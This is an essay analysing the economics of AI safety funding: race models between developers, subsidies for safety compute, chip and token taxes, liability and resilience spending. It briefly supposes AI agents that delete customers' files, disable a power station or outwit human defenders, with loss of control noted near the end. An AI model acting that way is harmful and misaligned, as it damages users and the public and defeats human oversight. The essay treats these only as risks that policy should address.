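Safety compute grows most when θ is 2, the case where disaster becomes more likely. Developers also spend 11 percent more money on safety in that case, but this isn't enough to offset the added risk from their more powerful models. A rising safety budget is therefore weak evidence that AI is getting safer.

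Discounting only safety compute works better. With θ at 2, halving its price lowers the chance of disaster from 19 to 16.5 percent. Developers respond by buying 13 percent more compute for performance, which cancels some of the gain.

Jensen and colleagues also considered discounts for a single developer. A small discount can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race, but a large enough one makes disaster very unlikely, because competitors can't keep up and the favoured developer can be careful without losing its lead. This assumes that performance matters only for winning. A company that earns more from a better model, even without competitors, would still have a reason to hurry.

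Giving the discount to the more cautious developer can also backfire unless the difference in caution is large, because the less cautious one cuts corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many values but didn't prove them.

Nobody has a good estimate of θ for today's models. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. If so, θ may be low. The argument is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files, but less convincing for dangers that fall mainly on other people.

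### More rivals, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more companies compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

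Above a critical number of companies, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the companies themselves, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that dropping out wouldn't protect a company from a catastrophe that a competitor caused. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because companies have enough resources for both speed and care, but above it, it makes AGI more dangerous.

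Both models suggest that a government shouldn't just subsidise AI developers and hope they spend the money on safety. It could instead pay for safety compute specifically, or limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a cautious public AI project, which could lead private companies to slow down. But nobody knows whether today's market is above or below the critical number. Leaving one or two companies in charge of the most powerful AI also has political dangers that neither model includes.

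Gan's three-developer model gives a rough idea of how much racing could weaken safety spending. If the developers decided together, they would accept another month's delay whenever it lowered the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A developer deciding alone would accept it only if the hazard fell by at least 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the other 7.5 because it could lose the prize by delaying.

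| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three developers race, 5% of compute for safety | 75% |
| They race with 25% for safety | 54% |
| One nearly stops capability research, the others race | 57% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 33% |
| Common speed limit, delay of at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common speed limit, no maximum delay | 6% |
| Common speed limit and 25% for safety | 4% |

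With a 25 percent safety share, the developers in the model raise capability research from half of their compute to 75 percent. If they kept it at half, the risk would fall to about 46 percent, as in Gan's single-company model. The increase undoes about a quarter of that improvement. It is probably an overestimate, because the model ignores customers' payments and so leaves no compute for serving customers, while real companies need the revenue.

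The importance of the prize is also partly an assumption. Gan assumed that racing developers would put half of their compute into capability research, then set the strength of competition to produce that split. A developer deciding alone requires 33 times as much benefit from a delay as the group would if the starting risk is 75 percent, but 7 times as much if it is 25 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, two companies face danger only when AI capability gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as researchers learn more. If the danger is great enough, the companies restrain themselves without government intervention. Faster safety progress also favours restraint, because a company that stays at the threshold can then improve its products more quickly. But however fast safety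 progresses, each company may still race because it expects the other to, unless the danger is great enough.

### Three objections to spending more

One objection to safety spending is that safety research can also make AI more capable, and so bring the danger closer. In Gan's model of the race, finishing a month sooner adds about 6 percent to the accumulated hazard, whether the starting risk is 75 or 25 percent. A safety project that accidentally saved developers a month would therefore have to reduce the hazard by about 6 percent to avoid increasing the overall risk.

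Many projects could probably meet that standard. Spillovers also have a benefit, because companies are more willing to adopt a safety method that improves their products. The objection is strongest against methods that speed up capability research a lot and reduce danger only a little, and weakest against tests and monitoring. Funders can take this into account when they choose projects, but outsiders have no reliable way to measure spillovers in advance.

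A second objection is that companies will relabel ordinary product work as safety. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, and OpenAI has already widened the stated purpose of its 2023 compute pledge.

An otherwise helpful subsidy for safety compute can do harm if developers relabel their other compute as safety research. In the example with θ at 2, halving the price of safety compute lowers the chance of disaster to 16.5 percent. If developers could get the same discount on all their compute by calling it safety research, the chance would rise to 21.7 percent. Requiring companies to publish subsidised work, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would make relabelling less profitable. So would giving the money to universities and nonprofits that don't sell AI models, though they need access to companies' models to use it well.

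The third objection is that spending can become a substitute for slowing down or for regulation. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, such an accord can lower the risk by improving safety work, but it leaves each company with the same reason to race. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Mills (2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*) that he doesn't believe companies can scale AI safely, and that they should stop using their computing power to improve models.

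The 6 percent risk under a common speed limit makes this objection look stronger than it is. To lower the risk that far, developers would have to cut capability research to 0.06 percent of their compute and take 69 months instead of 18, which no government seems likely to require. If the delay is limited to a year, the risk is 47 percent, not much lower than the 54 percent from more safety research alone.

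Spending and slowing down can also support each other. In 2026, for example, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and halted some training. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies have a harder time holding back when they can hide new capabilities from each other for a while, because one can build a lead before the other reacts. Funding outside evaluators to work inside the companies could shorten the time that capabilities stay hidden. There is little direct evidence on whether safety spending makes governments less willing to regulate.

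### Four ways to raise the money

| Source | Who bears the cost | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI chips | Chip makers, AI companies and their customers | Small, and could go either way |
| Public grants | Taxpayers | None directly, but safer models may encourage speed |
| Company mandates | Shareholders and customers | Doesn't limit speed unless combined with a cap on capability research |
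| Liability | Shareholders and insurers, after harm occurs | Weakens the incentive to race, up to what the company can pay |

Jones has raised the idea of a chip tax without proposing a rate. If half of this year's American AI investment goes on chips and companies buy as many as before, a tax of under 1 percent would fund a programme of $2 billion a year, but raising his $100 billion would take a tax of about 34 percent. Companies would surely buy fewer chips if they were taxed, so these rates are probably too low.

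A chip tax is better at raising money than at slowing the race. In the example based on Jensen and colleagues' model, a 10 percent rise in the price of compute lowers the chance of disaster from 19 to 18.6 percent if θ is 2, and raises it to 19.3 percent if θ is 0.5. How the government uses the revenue could easily affect that chance more than the price rise does.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, instead propose a "token tax" on the use of models, charged at the point of sale. The tax is meant to deal with AI's economic effects, such as the loss of tax revenue from wages, but a government could spend some of the proceeds on safety. In a race, however, companies might respond by moving chips from serving customers to capability research, which the tax would not cover.

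Public grants spread the cost over all taxpayers, including people who hardly use AI. That is easier to defend if AI endangers everyone, but it relieves AI companies of a cost they create. Grants also don't penalise developers for moving fast. If grants make safety research more productive, developers in Gan's model respond by racing faster, which undoes 26 to 34 percent of the benefit but leaves most of it intact.

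A mandate to spend on safety makes the companies pay, though they can pass some of the cost on to customers. It has to cover all serious competitors, because a company that complied alone would fall behind, but foreign companies are harder to regulate. Even if every company had to devote a minimum amount of compute to safety, companies could take that compute from their customers and keep racing. The AI Futures Project therefore also proposes a minimum for the compute used to serve customers.

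Liability targets the externality most directly, because it makes a developer pay for harm to others. In Gan's model, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent if each developer counts all the hazard its research adds. That hazard includes only losses to the industry, not to the public. Liability gives companies a reason to pay for safety research themselves, though it doesn't provide a research budget. Tan's *The Suicide Region*, which models a race between countries, calculates how much private liability would make it worthwhile to wait.

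Liability is limited because a company can't pay more than it is worth. At $10 million per life, about 200,000 deaths would wipe out a company worth $2 trillion. Anything worse would cost its shareholders nothing extra, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Governments could partly fix this by fining companies for dangerous near misses or requiring insurance before release. Liability should work best against accidents that are serious but survivable, and the worst cases still need rules or public money.

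### Spending on resilience instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would put much more of the money into resilience, which means helping society withstand harm from AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call alignment "only one part" of the defences they want and resilience the most neglected part. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making one company's models safe won't stop someone from misusing another's. They also think the pace of change will depend more on institutions than on AI capabilities, a view two of them developed in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

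Resilience has an advantage in a race because it doesn't depend on the developers' cooperation. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is protected whichever company's AI disables them. The money could buy things such as backup systems, staff training and better defences for power grids. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against the risks. Many of these measures would also help against storms and ordinary hackers, so they could be worth buying even if AI turns out to be fairly safe.

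Resilience is probably no longer the most neglected part by funding. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* That is more than ten times what governments and foundations are spending on AI safety this year, although the foundation will presumably pay it out over many years. In Britain's October 2026 package, biosecurity and cyber defence got about two and a half times as much as the AI Security Institute. Kapoor and colleagues may be judging neglect by the attention resilience gets or the money it needs.

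Resilience's main weakness is that it may fail in the worst cases. Backup generators help after an AI agent disables a power station, but not much against an AI that can outwit the people defending the grid. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such systems will appear as suddenly as some forecasters expect. In their first tests, AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers they produced. But Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August, so those results could soon be out of date. People who mainly fear accidents and misuse have good reason to favour resilience, but if the main fear is losing control of AI, most of the money should still go to making the models safer.
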